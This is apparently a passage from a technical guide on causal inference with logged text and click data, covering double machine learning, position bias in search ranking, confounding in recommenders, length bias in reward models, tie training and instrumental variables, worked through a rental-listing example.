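With hundreds of recorded factors, analysts often use double machine learning. One model predicts the outcome from the confounders, and another predicts the treatment from them. The analyst subtracts each prediction from the actual value, then regresses the outcome remainders on the treatment remainders. In the rental log, models using only price predict a booking rate of 28.4% and a word-use rate of 80% for cheap listings, and 11.6% and 10% for luxury listings. Regressing the booking remainders on the word-use remainders gives a loss of 2.7 points, the same as the single-effect regression.

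Subtracting both predictions makes the method less sensitive to model errors, because the remaining bias depends mainly on products of those errors, which are very small when the errors themselves are small. The method also uses cross-fitting, in which each record's prediction comes from a model trained on other records, because a flexible model could otherwise partly memorise the outcomes it is meant to predict. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) uses cross-fitting in a doubly robust estimate for rankings.

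A developer may prefer to subtract the confounders' contribution from the reward and train on the remainder. Subtracting the whole outcome that the confounders predict on their own can remove part of the real effect. If the rental platform subtracted 28.4% from the reward of every cheap listing and 11.6% from that of every luxury one, titles with the word would score only 1.4 points worse than the others. Most cheap listings used the word, so their 28.4% average already reflects most of the harm it did to them. Price explains about half the variation in whether a title uses the word, and the subtraction removes the same share of the 2.7-point loss. It is better to fit bookings to price and the word together and subtract only the part due to price, which is 18.7 points for a cheap listing, because this preserves the full 2.7-point loss.

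In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used the simpler subtraction as a stress test. Rhee trained a reinforcement learning system on the records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The reward was based mainly on disability three months later, which largely reflects how ill patients were on arrival. In one version, the system's drug choices appeared to score 0.0101 higher than the physicians', on a scale where one step of the seven-level disability measure is worth 0.167. The p-value was 0.0002 and the approximate E-value was 18.

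Rhee then predicted outcomes from patients' condition before treatment and subtracted those predictions. The advantage fell to 0.0025, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rhee estimated that the subtraction could have removed up to 27% of a real effect, but restoring that much would raise the advantage only to about 0.0034. The high E-value did not rule out this problem because E-values address hidden factors, and the confounding came from severity, which was recorded.

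A small randomised sample can be used to estimate a recorded factor's effect, which is then subtracted. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) corrected ratings of AI responses for the order in which they appeared by comparing them with a later wave in which the order was random. The correction also shifts the ratings by the average gap between the waves, so it includes the effect of anything else that changed between them.

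### Comparing texts within a unit

Comparing two answers to the same question, or two headlines for the same story, can remove confounders that nobody recorded. Suppose the score of answer j to question i is

Y_ij = a_i + τ · T_ij + u_ij

where a_i stands for everything the answers share, such as the topic and the question's popularity, and u_ij for everything specific to one answer. Subtracting one answer's score from the other's cancels a_i. Questions whose answers all have the feature, or all lack it, contribute nothing to the estimate.

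The comparison does not remove u_ij, which includes posting time. Suppose each of 1,000 questions has one answer with a list and one without. The earlier answer gets 400 views and the later one 200, and 5% of views lead to an upvote regardless of format. If the list came first in 60% of cases, answers with lists average 16 votes and the others 14. Lists appear to add two votes even though the format has no effect. The difference disappears when the group of questions where the list came first and the group where it came second are given equal weight.

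Dividing votes by views would also work in this example, but it could mislead on a forum that shows highly rated answers first. Votes increase views on such a forum, so views are partly a result of the outcome. Posting order is a safer control because later votes cannot change it.

A similar problem occurs when editors replace a headline that is doing badly, because the new headline runs when the story is older and perhaps in a less prominent place. Answers or headlines that appear together may also compete, which again creates spillovers.

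### Search clicks and position

Adjustment of click logs has been tested longest in search engines. People click results near the top more often partly because they look there first. Comparing results within one search does not solve this problem. If someone clicks the third result after skipping the first two, the developer can infer a preference for the third. But Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that such comparisons only ever favor a lower result over a higher one, so a system trained on them tends to reverse the existing order.

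Their solution was to weight each click by the chance that a user examined its position. If a user clicks whenever a result is both examined and relevant, then

P(click at rank r) = p_r · P(relevant)

where p_r is the probability of examining rank r. Giving each click a weight of 1/p_r cancels the effect of position. If users examine the tenth result 10% of the time, a click there counts ten times as much as a click on a result that everyone examines.

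To estimate p_r, Joachims and colleagues ran a seven-day experiment on a search engine for scientific articles. They swapped the top result with one from a random rank among the first 21 and measured how much the top result's click rate fell when it moved. They then trained a weighted ranker on 21 days of ordinary clicks and tested it live by mixing its results with those of a ranker trained without weights. The weighted ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

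In simulations, more click data improved the weighted ranker but hardly helped the unweighted one. With little data, the unweighted ranker did better because large weights made the weighted ranker unstable. Overestimating small examination probabilities did little harm, but underestimating them could do substantial harm.

### The test on Baidu's search data

A much larger test gave less encouraging results. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, used logs from Baidu, the Chinese search engine. They trained rankers on about 1.8 million search sessions and evaluated them on 6,985 queries for which experts had rated the relevance of results. The scores below give more credit for placing relevant results near the top:

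| Ranker | Training objective | No correction | Position weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | One result at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Small model | Whole list | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Language model trained from scratch | One result at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Language model trained from scratch | Whole list | 8.48 | 7.45 |

The language models were trained on a larger set of clicks from the same source. A random order scored 6.69, and BM25, an old keyword-matching formula, scored 9.54. Other correction methods helped in some cases, but no click-trained ranker came close to BM25's score.

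Several estimation methods showed strong position bias in the log. Correcting for it consistently improved click predictions but did not consistently improve rankings by the experts' standards.

Position bias is probably not the main reason for the low scores, because even rankers that received the BM25 score as an input did worse than BM25 alone. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues suggest several other explanations. One is that the training data contained only top-ten results, while the experts also rated documents ranked much lower. Another is that experts may judge relevance differently from people who are searching for themselves. The test shows that a correction can fit clicks better without improving the result a developer cares about, but not that weighting fails to find what users want. Settling that would take a live comparison like the one on the scientific search engine.

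### When relevance confounds the propensities

The Baidu estimates of position bias relied partly on documents that had appeared at different ranks for the same query. The researchers warn that these rank changes were probably not random. If Baidu moved a document up when the context made it more relevant, some of the extra clicks came from its relevance rather than its higher rank.

The resulting error can be large. Suppose users examine every first result and half of second results, and 60% of first results and 30% of second results are relevant. The click rates are then 60% and 15%. An analyst who attributed the whole difference to position would estimate that users examine only a quarter of second results. Clicks on second results would then get a weight of 4 instead of 2, and second results would appear as relevant as first ones. Swapping results at random would reveal the mistake, because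 a result moved from first to second place would lose only half its clicks.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) explains when a log can be used to separate the effect of position on clicks from the effect of relevance. The paper studies a common model that adds a score for position to a score for relevance and converts the sum to a click probability. If each document appears at only one rank, raising a rank's position score and lowering the relevance scores of the documents shown there by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged, so the log cannot show which scores are right. Documents that appear at several ranks can make it possible to separate the two effects, as can similar documents at different ranks if the model gives similar documents similar scores.

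The quality of the old ranker does not matter if the model can represent users' behaviour correctly and the scores can be separated using the log. Otherwise, a ranker that consistently places certain documents in certain positions can increase the errors. In one simulation, the old ranker used 136 features and the new model saw only 100, which distorted the estimated effect of position. Weighting documents by their chance of appearing at each rank reduced the distortion when some rankings were random, but not when the old ranker always produced the same order. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke advise developers to check whether prediction errors correlate with position. Adding features can reduce those errors, but also makes similar documents harder to find at different ranks.

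Recent work offers several partial remedies:

- *LLMs for estimating positional bias in logged interaction data* (2025) uses relevance scores from a language model that has not been trained on the clicks. This works if position says nothing more about relevance once the score is known, which would fail if the search engine knew something useful that the language model did not.
- Niu (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, shows that propensities for an average user are biased when people differ both in what they search for and in how they examine results. The remedy is to take the user into account.
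- *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the randomness in users' clicks when the ranker itself has none. It needs good estimates of how click probabilities would change under the new ranking.

Another proposal adjusts the propensities for relevance directly. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) objects that this approach treats unclicked results near the top as more likely to be irrelevant, even though a good search engine puts relevant results there. Users who find many relevant results may still click only one or two.

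Even perfect examination probabilities would not remove every bias. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, note that people may click a top result because they trust the search engine, and that an unrecorded intention can affect both which results appear and which are relevant. Their method, which handles trust as well as position, raised a ranking score from 0.715 to 0.740 on a benchmark with both biases. Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, proves that weighting and similar corrections can be unbiased only if the chance of a click at each position rises linearly with relevance.

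### Confounding from discarded data

The simulation with 36 missing features shows a problem that developers can cause themselves. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, a study from the advertising company Criteo, simulates a recommender over several days. At first the recommender chooses items at random, so a model trained on the log can safely ignore any user feature. The recommender then uses one feature, x₁, to choose items, and later adds another, x₂.

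Suppose the engineers decide that x₂ is not worth the trouble and return to the old model. They train it on the previous day's log, when x₂ still influenced which items users saw. If x₂ also affects clicks, it is now a hidden confounder. In the simulation, the click rate fell the next day and recovered a day later, once the training log contained only choices made without x₂. With a for the item shown, the correct calculation for the day of the change is

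P(click | do(a), x₁) = Σ P(click | a, x₁, x₂) · P(x₂ | x₁)

where the sum runs over the values of x₂. The engineers have to fit a model that includes x₂ before they can safely stop using it.

An A/B test can prolong the confounding. Suppose version A uses only x₁, version B uses both features, and both train on the combined log. A's training data then include choices B made using x₂, so A remains confounded for as long as the test runs. The test will tend to overstate the value of x₂. Training each version on its own log solves this but leaves less data for each.

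Splitting a system into modules can have the same effect. One team may predict clicks and another the sales that follow, using different features, and the system multiplies their predictions to choose an item. Each model leaves out features that influenced the choice through the other model. When two teams control separate decisions about the same recommendation, the Criteo study recommends fitting one model with all the features and then training simpler decision rules against its predictions. The study demonstrates the feature-dropping and A/B problems only in simulation, so it does not show how much they affect real systems.

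### Controlling for too much

Reward models often favour long answers, and developers try to remove that preference, but a reasonable correction can go too far. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) standardises reward and length within each prompt, fits a straight line to the relationship and subtracts it, so the corrected reward has no linear correlation with length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes an earlier method that allows a curved relationship by treating the score as the true reward plus a term that depends only on length.

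These corrections can remove real quality along with the bias. Suppose short answers to a question average 50 points. Adding 100 words of padding raises the rating to 52, and adding a worked example of the same length raises it to 58. If half the long answers are padded and half contain examples, long answers average 5 points more than short ones. Subtracting those 5 points leaves padded answers at 47 and answers with examples at 53. The correction should have subtracted only the 2 points that padding adds, leaving them at 50 and 56.

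*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a similar trade-off when varying the strength of its correction. The strongest correction minimised the measured bias but sharply reduced accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A moderate correction lowered the bias substantially and gave the best accuracy.

The right controls depend on which effect the developer wants to measure, as *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) explains for regression in general. A developer who wants to know whether worked examples improve answers should not control for length, because adding an example makes an answer longer. Measuring the effect of length itself on approval requires holding the content fixed, which is difficult when length, detail and tone change together.

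## Separating one feature of a text from the rest

Length, detail and tone tend to change together because one writer chooses all of them at once. Someone who answers a question politely may also know more and write more. Even a log with every relevant fact about the reader may not show whether the politeness itself affected the reader's response.

### What random assignment leaves mixed together

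Suppose a rental platform's support staff answer a common question about refunds, and guests say whether the reply satisfied them. A blunt, uninformative reply satisfies 30% of annoyed guests. Politeness adds 5 percentage points, useful information adds 20, and calm guests are satisfied 20 points more often. Half the replies are polite. Of these, 80% contain useful information, compared with 20% of the blunt ones. Staff match the guest's tone, so 70% of polite replies go to calm guests, compared with 30% of blunt ones.

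In the log, polite replies satisfy 65% of guests and blunt ones 40%. The platform then sends the same replies to new guests at random, and the rates become 61% and 44%.

| | Due to politeness | Due to information | Due to guest's mood | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 5 | 12 | 8 | 25 |
| Replies assigned at random | 5 | 12 | 0 | 17 |
| Only politeness changed | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Random assignment removes the 8 points due to the guest's mood but not the 12 points due to information, because the information is part of the reply. The platform could compare polite and blunt replies that are equally informative, but only if someone has coded how informative each reply is. Any other uncoded feature of the replies could cause the same problem.

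The random trial is still a sound way to choose between two particular replies. But a reward model has to score texts that nobody has written yet, so it has to estimate what each feature contributes. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) makes a similar point about a lecturer who wants a course description that attracts students. Almost no description appears twice in the university's records, and nobody would want to give every course the same one. The lecturer needs to know which features raise enrolment and which of those can be changed. For a course on Bayesian statistics, the lecturer can make the description livelier but can't change the subject to organic chemistry.

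Lin and colleagues distinguish a feature's natural effect from its isolated effect. The natural effect, here 17 points, includes everything that usually accompanies the feature. The isolated effect, here 5 points, is what remains when texts with and without the feature have the same mixture of everything else. A writing model trained on the natural effect could add courtesies to empty replies, because its training would credit the courtesies alone with 17 points.

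### An experiment with politicians' biographies

The political scientists Christian Fong and Justin Grimmer demonstrated the problem in an experiment with real texts. They took 1,246 Wikipedia biographies of congressional candidates and asked 1,886 voters to each rate up to four of them, chosen at random, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They used a statistical model to find ten recurring features, then estimated how ratings varied with each one. Biographies that mentioned military experience received significantly warmer ratings.

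Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, explain that because researchers can usually randomise only whole texts, this approach has to assume that any unlisted feature that affects readers is uncorrelated with the listed ones. That is a strong assumption for biographies. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compare two biographies from the experiment, one with a military background and one without, which also differ in education, marital status, family, length and level of detail.

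### Why controlling for the whole text fails

An analyst who doesn't know which other features matter can't control for all of them by giving the full text to a language model, because the full text also reveals the treatment. When the treatment is politeness, a polite email has a propensity of 1 and a blunt one has a propensity of 0. No blunt email has the same words as a polite one, so overlap fails completely and the analyst has no matching emails to compare. The same happens when the treatment is a topic.

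Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, argue that the analyst can discard much of the text. Words that only signal politeness are not confounders, and without them the rest of the text may no longer reveal whether it was polite. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a language model with two outputs, one predicting the outcome if the text is polite and the other if it is not.
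2. Keep only these two predictions for each text, and estimate the propensity for politeness from them.
3. Combine the predictions and propensities in a doubly robust estimate.

The two numbers are enough because they summarise everything in the text that affects the outcome. The method assumes that the text contains every common cause of politeness and the outcome, that readers perceive the tone the writer intended, and that the tone can't be determined from the two numbers. It also relies on extrapolation, because the output for blunt texts is trained only on blunt texts, but the analyst uses it to predict how polite texts would have done had they been blunt.

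Gui and Veitch applied the method to consumers' complaints about financial companies. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, politeness appeared to raise the chance by 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 to 23. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because in simulations with a known effect, the 95% intervals contained that effect only 57% to 87% of the time.

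The method did much worse on the biographies. Imai and Nakamura used it to estimate the effect of a military background and got a gain of 45.7 points on the 100-point scale. An older method that uses only the predicted outcomes gave a loss of 4.3. Both methods train a language model to predict the treatment as well as the outcome, which makes the model more likely to keep the information that the analyst needs to discard. All 5,291 ratings had an estimated propensity below 1% or above 99%.

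### Using a language model's own representation

Imai and Nakamura's alternative uses a language model whose internal workings can be inspected. Researchers have it write the texts, or repeat existing ones word for word, and save the internal numbers from which it produces each text. For the biographies, they used a version of Meta's Llama 3, which gave 4,096 numbers per text. A second network compresses these numbers into a summary that predicts readers' ratings, with separate predictions for texts with and without the feature. The researchers estimate propensities from the summary only after it is fixed, so the summary is never trained to reveal the treatment.

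The key assumption is separability, meaning that someone could add or remove the feature without changing anything else in the text that affects readers. On the biographies, the method estimated that a military background raised ratings by 4.9 points, with a confidence interval from 1.9 to 8.6. This is more plausible than 45.7, but it doesn't prove that the method works, because nobody knows the true effect. Simulations with known effects provide better evidence, and in these the method had less bias than competing methods as long as separability held. When Imai and Nakamura defined the treatment and the confounder as two topics that shared most of their keywords, every method did badly, including their own. Propensities near zero were a warning sign of this failure.

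Prompting a language model to write text with a given feature does not by itself remove the confounding. A model asked for a biography of a veteran may also change the candidate's education or family, because those details correlate with military service in its training data.

### How much of the text to keep

Lin and colleagues describe a trade-off in how to summarize the rest of the text. A more detailed summary leaves out fewer confounders, but it also predicts the feature more accurately, which weakens overlap. To estimate the isolated effect, the analyst can average over the other features as they occur in the whole collection or only as they occur in texts that have the feature. The second option needs less overlap because it doesn't require estimating the effect of adding the feature to texts that could not have had it.

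They tested the method on Amazon reviews with artificial helpfulness votes that depended on ten categories of words, such as internet slang. As they increased the number of categories they controlled for from two to nine, the estimates approached the true effects even though overlap got worse. This was an easy case because the nine categories and the treatment together covered everything in the text that affected the votes. On the Reddit posts about weight-loss drugs, shorter representations of the text sometimes worked better. Compressing two language models' representations to 200 numbers each moved both estimates from outside the clinical trial's confidence interval to inside it.

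Wibisono and Wang cite a warning from Tierney and colleagues that a summary can still bias the result if it encodes the treatment, so an analyst should check the estimated propensities even when the summary is short.

### Rewriting a text to change one feature

A researcher can make similar texts with and without a feature instead of finding them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) do this in *RATE* to find out which features a reward model responds to. They ask a language model to rewrite a response and change only one feature, for example by making a positive tone negative. They can then score both versions, because a reward model can score any text.

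Rewriting a text to change one feature often changes others. In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and asked GPT-4o to rewrite them to begin with a consonant, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review scored −7.6 before rewriting and −5.6 afterwards, which made an initial vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points.

Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting the text twice. The second rewrite restores the vowel but leaves the typos corrected, and it also scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel has no effect. As they added more typos, estimates from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while those from two rewrites stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

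The method assumes that side effects are equally likely in both directions. It would fail if, for example, the language model corrected typos when making a text more positive but not when making it more negative. It also assumes that the side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the feature.

Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models and found that length had a much smaller effect than a plain comparison of long and short responses suggested. Much of the apparent preference for length may have come from other features of long responses. One model designed to reduce this preference had improved less than it seemed, and may have started to penalise complexity instead.

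RATE measures what a reward model rewards, which may differ from what readers value. If confounding in the log led the model to reward jargon, RATE will accurately measure that effect. To find out whether readers also prefer jargon, researchers have to show them the rewritten texts, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

### When people and models write together

A text can also develop over several rounds, with a language model suggesting passages and a person editing them. Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2024) study which editing habits improve the result in *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration*. Each edit influences the model's next suggestion, which influences both the next edit and the final text. The suggestion therefore mediates the earlier edit's effect on the final text and confounds the later edit's effect.

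Suppose that making the first passage more formal raises the chance of a good next suggestion from 40% to 80%, and that final texts score 70 after a good suggestion and 50 after a poor one. This first edit then raises the expected score by 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. Comparing only texts with equally good suggestions would put this effect at zero. But ignoring the suggestions would bias the estimated effect of the second edit if people edit good suggestions differently from poor ones.

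The g-formula handles both problems. With l₁ and l₂ for the model's two suggestions and a₁ and a₂ for the person's edits, the average outcome of a chosen pair of edits is

E[Y(a₁, a₂)] = Σ E[Y | l₁, a₁, l₂, a₂] · P(l₂ | l₁, a₁) · P(l₁)

where the sum runs over all possible suggestions. The formula compares texts with the same suggestions, then weights each suggestion by how often it would follow the chosen first edit.

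Exact edits rarely recur, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect of a small shift in style, such as making every edit slightly more formal. Almost any passage can become a little more formal, which makes overlap more plausible. They combine G-estimation, a family of methods for treatments given in sequence, with a neural network that reduces each edit to a few numbers describing its style. On three datasets, their method reduced confounding and predicted the results of alternative edits better than competing methods.

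The approach assumes that the earlier suggestions and edits capture everything that influences both the next edit and the outcome. Zhang and colleagues think this is often true, but it may fail when a short editing history doesn't reveal how skilled the writer is. Skilled writers may prefer certain edits and also produce better texts for other reasons.

### Reward models that ignore a feature

A developer who already knows that a feature should not count can try to train a reward model that ignores it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, do this for length. Their reward model produces two scores, Q for quality and L for length. During training it uses the sum of the two to predict which response people preferred, along with a penalty of

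|corr(Q, length)| − corr(L, length)

where corr is the correlation across a batch of responses. The penalty is smallest when L follows length perfectly and Q is uncorrelated with it. A further penalty keeps the two scores from relying on the same internal features. The developer then discards L and trains the writing model on Q alone.

The correlation between Q and length was only −0.03, and accuracy on unseen pairs was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. But the quality score was still much better at recognising good long responses than good short ones:

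| Reward model | Correct when people preferred the longer response | Correct when they preferred the shorter one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When people preferred the shorter response, ODIN was still wrong more often than right. One possible reason is that the penalty uses a correlation across responses to many prompts, while people choose between responses to the same prompt. A score can be uncorrelated with length overall and still favour the longer of two answers to one question. Forcing the correlation to zero can also remove real quality from the score, as with the worked examples earlier.

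Invariance is a more precise goal. An invariant reward model gives the same score to two versions of a text that differ only in the irrelevant feature. If that feature is length, long answers can still score higher on average when they contain more valuable content. Developers can encourage invariance by adding pairs of such versions to the training data.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, call these pairs ties and analyse their effect on DPO. In their simplified model, an irrelevant feature can gain weight either because preferred responses have more of it on average or because it is correlated with something people value. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, say the problem remains even with unlimited data and correct labels.

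Each tie contains two equally good responses, and a coin toss decides which one counts as preferred. If m is the difference between the scores that the model gives them, the average loss is

−½ · [ ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m) ]

The loss on a tie is lowest when the score difference m is 0, where it equals 0.69. At m = 2 it is 1.13, so training pushes the two scores together. If the model already scores the two texts equally, the tie has no effect.

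In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this fact to choose the most useful ties. They first train a model on ordinary preferences, then keep the ties on which its two scores differ most. In one test, a small Llama model had to recommend the better of two hotels. Only price, distance and star rating mattered. Seven other details, such as the age of the building, were correlated with better hotels in the training data but with worse hotels in the test data. With 500 selected ties the model chose correctly 92.1% of the time, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties chosen at random. In a similar test, in which the researchers had added emojis mostly to the preferred responses, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

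In both tests the researchers had created the irrelevant feature themselves and knew how to change it without affecting quality. Developers working with real logs seldom know this. In a comment on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader objected that developers can't observe true quality, only how good a response looks after careful inspection. A co-author agreed that ties can't teach a model to judge quality better than careful inspection does. Ties can still reduce the model's reliance on what looks good at a glance, provided careful judges rate both responses equally.

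### Shortcuts that nobody has named

Ties and length penalties require a developer to name the feature or know how to vary it. *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift* (2024) tries to avoid this requirement. Suppose a model learns to judge whether reviews are positive, and most of the training reviews that mention Amazon are positive. The model may treat the name as a sign of approval, then fail when reviews that mention Amazon become mostly negative.

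The method splits the model's representation of a text into a high-level part, which should capture stable meaning, and a low-level part, which should capture cues whose link to the answer may change. It takes the low-level part from an early layer of the network and adjusts for it when predicting. In tests with the language model BERT, using training texts with planted misleading cues, the method outperformed general-purpose techniques for handling changes in data. If the split fails to separate meaning from cues, the method behaves much like ordinary fine-tuning.

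The approach suits surface cues such as a website's name or Loghmani's "Happy Monday!". It is less likely to help with flattery or expertise, which affect the meaning of a text and could end up in the part the method treats as stable.

### When the feature should matter

ODIN and tie training both assume that the true reward does not depend on the feature they remove. This assumption is easier to defend for emojis than for price or season. A reward model that ignored price and season would give poor advice. Guests have good reason to prefer cheaper places, and price was one of the factors that made a hotel better in the hotel test. A title that mentions a log fire may attract guests in December but have no effect in July.

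The answer is to remove only the part of the reward that is the same for every title. If z stands for the price and season, the expected number of bookings can be written as

b(z) + q(title, z)

The first term, b(z), is what a listing would gain from its price and season under some standard title. It is the same for every title the host might choose, so removing it cannot change which title is best. The second term, q, is the title's own contribution, which may depend on z. In the rental log, "affordable" took 2 points off cheap listings and 4 off luxury listings. The reward model should therefore still receive price and season as inputs. Training it to carry no information about them would remove q's dependence on z along with b, so it could no longer learn that mentioning a log fire helps more in winter.

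## Using an instrumental variable or a proxy

A developer needs a record of the price to remove its contribution from a reward. If the rental log doesn't include prices, the platform may still be able to estimate the effect of the word "affordable", provided something unrelated to price led some hosts to use it. Such a factor is called an instrumental variable, or instrument. Another method, covered later in this section, uses proxies, which are imperfect indications of the missing price.

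### What makes an instrument valid

Suppose the platform picks half its hosts at random and shows them a writing tip that suggests the word "affordable". The tip is a valid instrument for the word if it meets three conditions:

1. It shifts the treatment, so hosts who see the tip use the word more often.
2. It shares no cause with the outcome. Price, season and location must not influence who sees the tip.
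3. It affects bookings only through the word.

The platform can test the first condition by comparing how often the two groups of hosts use the word. Random selection ensures the second, although the platform should check that its software worked, for example by comparing the groups' earlier bookings. If the instrument wasn't assigned at random, the platform can compare the groups only on the factors it recorded.

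No test can confirm the third condition. A host who reads the tip may also cut the price or replace the photographs. As a negative control, the platform could look at hosts who saw the tip when they could no longer edit their titles. If their bookings changed, the tip must work through something besides the title. Even if their bookings stayed the same, the tip could still have other effects on hosts who saw it while writing.

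### The ratio estimator

Let V be 1 for hosts who saw the tip and 0 for the others, and write the booking outcome as

Y = τT + R

where τ is the effect of the word and R is everything else that affects the booking, including the price. An ordinary regression of Y on T fails because R is correlated with T. Taking the covariance of both sides with V gives

Cov(V, Y) = τ · Cov(V, T) + Cov(V, R)

The second and third conditions make the last term zero, so τ = Cov(V, Y) / Cov(V, T). For a yes-or-no instrument this simplifies to a ratio of two differences:

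τ = ( E[Y | V = 1] − E[Y | V = 0] ) / ( E[T | V = 1] − E[T | V = 0] )

| | Titles with "affordable" | Booked |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts who saw the tip | 65% | 19.4% |
| Other hosts | 45% | 20.0% |
| Difference | +20 points | −0.6 points |

The tip lowered bookings by 0.6 points by adding the word to 20% of titles. The effect per added word is −0.6 / 0.20 = −3 points, which matches the answer from the log with prices. (The figures in this table follow from the earlier booking rates if the tip raises use of the word by 20 points in both price bands.)

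Two-stage least squares reaches the same answer by regression. The first stage predicts the treatment from the instrument, here as 0.45 + 0.20V. The second stage regresses bookings on that prediction, which gives a slope of −0.03. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) describes this as replacing the original action with a stand-in based purely on the instrument. The prediction varies only because of the tip, so it is unrelated to price. Unlike the simple ratio, the two-stage method can also handle several instruments and recorded factors at once.

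An analyst should use software written for instrumental-variable estimation. Running the two regressions by hand treats the predicted treatment as if it were the real one, which makes the standard errors too small, according to a freeCodeCamp tutorial on instruments for language-model routing.

### The price of an indirect comparison

If the platform could assign the word itself at random, it would need to detect a 3-point difference in bookings. With the tip, it has to detect a 0.6-point difference. Dividing by 0.20 multiplies the standard error by five, and standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the platform needs about 5² = 25 times as many listings when it uses the tip. To detect the effect four times out of five, it would need about 5,500 listings if it assigned the word directly and about 138,000 with the tip.

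An instrument is weak if it hardly shifts the treatment. Two-stage estimates then tend to move towards the confounded comparison, and their confidence intervals become unreliable. A common rule of thumb is that the first-stage F statistic, which measures how clearly the instrument predicts the treatment, should be at least 10. In a log of 2,000 listings, the tip would pass easily, with an F of about 84. But the estimated effect would still have a standard error of about 9 points, so an instrument can pass this check and still give an estimate too imprecise to use.

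A weak instrument also magnifies any violation of the third condition. Suppose the tip prompts some hosts to improve their photographs, which raises bookings by 0.5 points. The estimate changes from −3 to (−0.6 + 0.5) / 0.20 = −0.5 points. If the tip had raised use of the word by only 2 points, its effect through the word would be −0.06 points, and the estimate would be (−0.06 + 0.5) / 0.02 = 22 points. That is further from the truth than the raw comparison's gain of 10.5 points.

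### Whose effect it measures

Many hosts would use the word with or without the tip, and others would never use it, so their bookings contribute nothing to the difference between the groups. If the tip never makes a host avoid the word, the ratio is the average effect among listings whose hosts would use the word only with the tip.

This average depends on who those hosts are. The word's effect is −2 points for cheap listings and −4 for luxury ones. If the tip raised use of the word by 5 points among cheap listings and 35 among luxury ones, the estimate would be −3.75 points. Another valid instrument that mostly moved hosts of cheap listings would give an estimate closer to −2. Two valid instruments can therefore give different estimates, which makes it hard to test one against the other.

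The average is meaningless if the tip makes some hosts add the word and others drop it. Suppose that of every 100 hosts, 30 add the word and lose 2 points each, while 10 drop it out of irritation and gain 4 points each. Use of the word rises by 20 percentage points and average bookings fall by 0.2 points, so the ratio is −1 point, a smaller loss than the word causes in either group.

A single instrument also cannot separate several features of a text. Suppose the tip raises use of "affordable" by 20 points and use of "cosy" by 10. With a and b for the effects of the two words, the experiment shows only that

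0.20a + 0.10b = −0.6

"Affordable" could subtract 3 points and "cosy" none, or "affordable" could subtract none and "cosy" 6. A second tip would help if it shifted the use of the two words in a different ratio from the first. In a linear model, an analyst needs at least one instrument for each feature. Imai and Nakamura described each candidate's biography with 4,096 numbers, so estimating a separate effect for each number would take 4,096 instruments.

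### Instruments in existing logs

Economists often find instruments in events that nobody planned as experiments. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) gives the example of an airline that wants to know how ticket prices affect sales. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a model trained on past records may wrongly predict that raising prices increases sales. Fuel price can serve as an instrument because it affects ticket prices and, Shao assumes, is unrelated to demand. Even this standard example is open to question, because expensive fuel also makes driving more expensive and may lead some people to fly instead. Text logs contain several similar candidates for instruments.

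A chatbot company may send each request to one of two models at random. If users can switch models afterwards, the initial assignment is a good instrument for the model they end up using. It is a poor instrument for a response feature such as brevity, because the models probably also differ in accuracy and tone. Routing that depends on server load is not random, since busy hours bring different users and questions.

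**Old A/B assignments.** Companies often keep records of which users saw which version of a product. The assignment was random, so it meets the second condition. But most versions change several things at once, as when Meta's character chatbots gained image generation, so the assignment is a poor instrument for writing style alone. A large collection of old tests may change features in enough different proportions to separate their effects, although each test may be a weak instrument. *Learning Surrogate Indices from Historical A/Bs* (Kallus, 2025) considers using such collections for a related purpose, learning to combine short-term measures into a substitute for a long-term outcome.

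**Outages.** If a writing assistant fails for an afternoon, hosts write their titles without it. The failure may be related to bookings, because heavy traffic can cause outages and also change who is booking. The same fault may also slow down the booking page.

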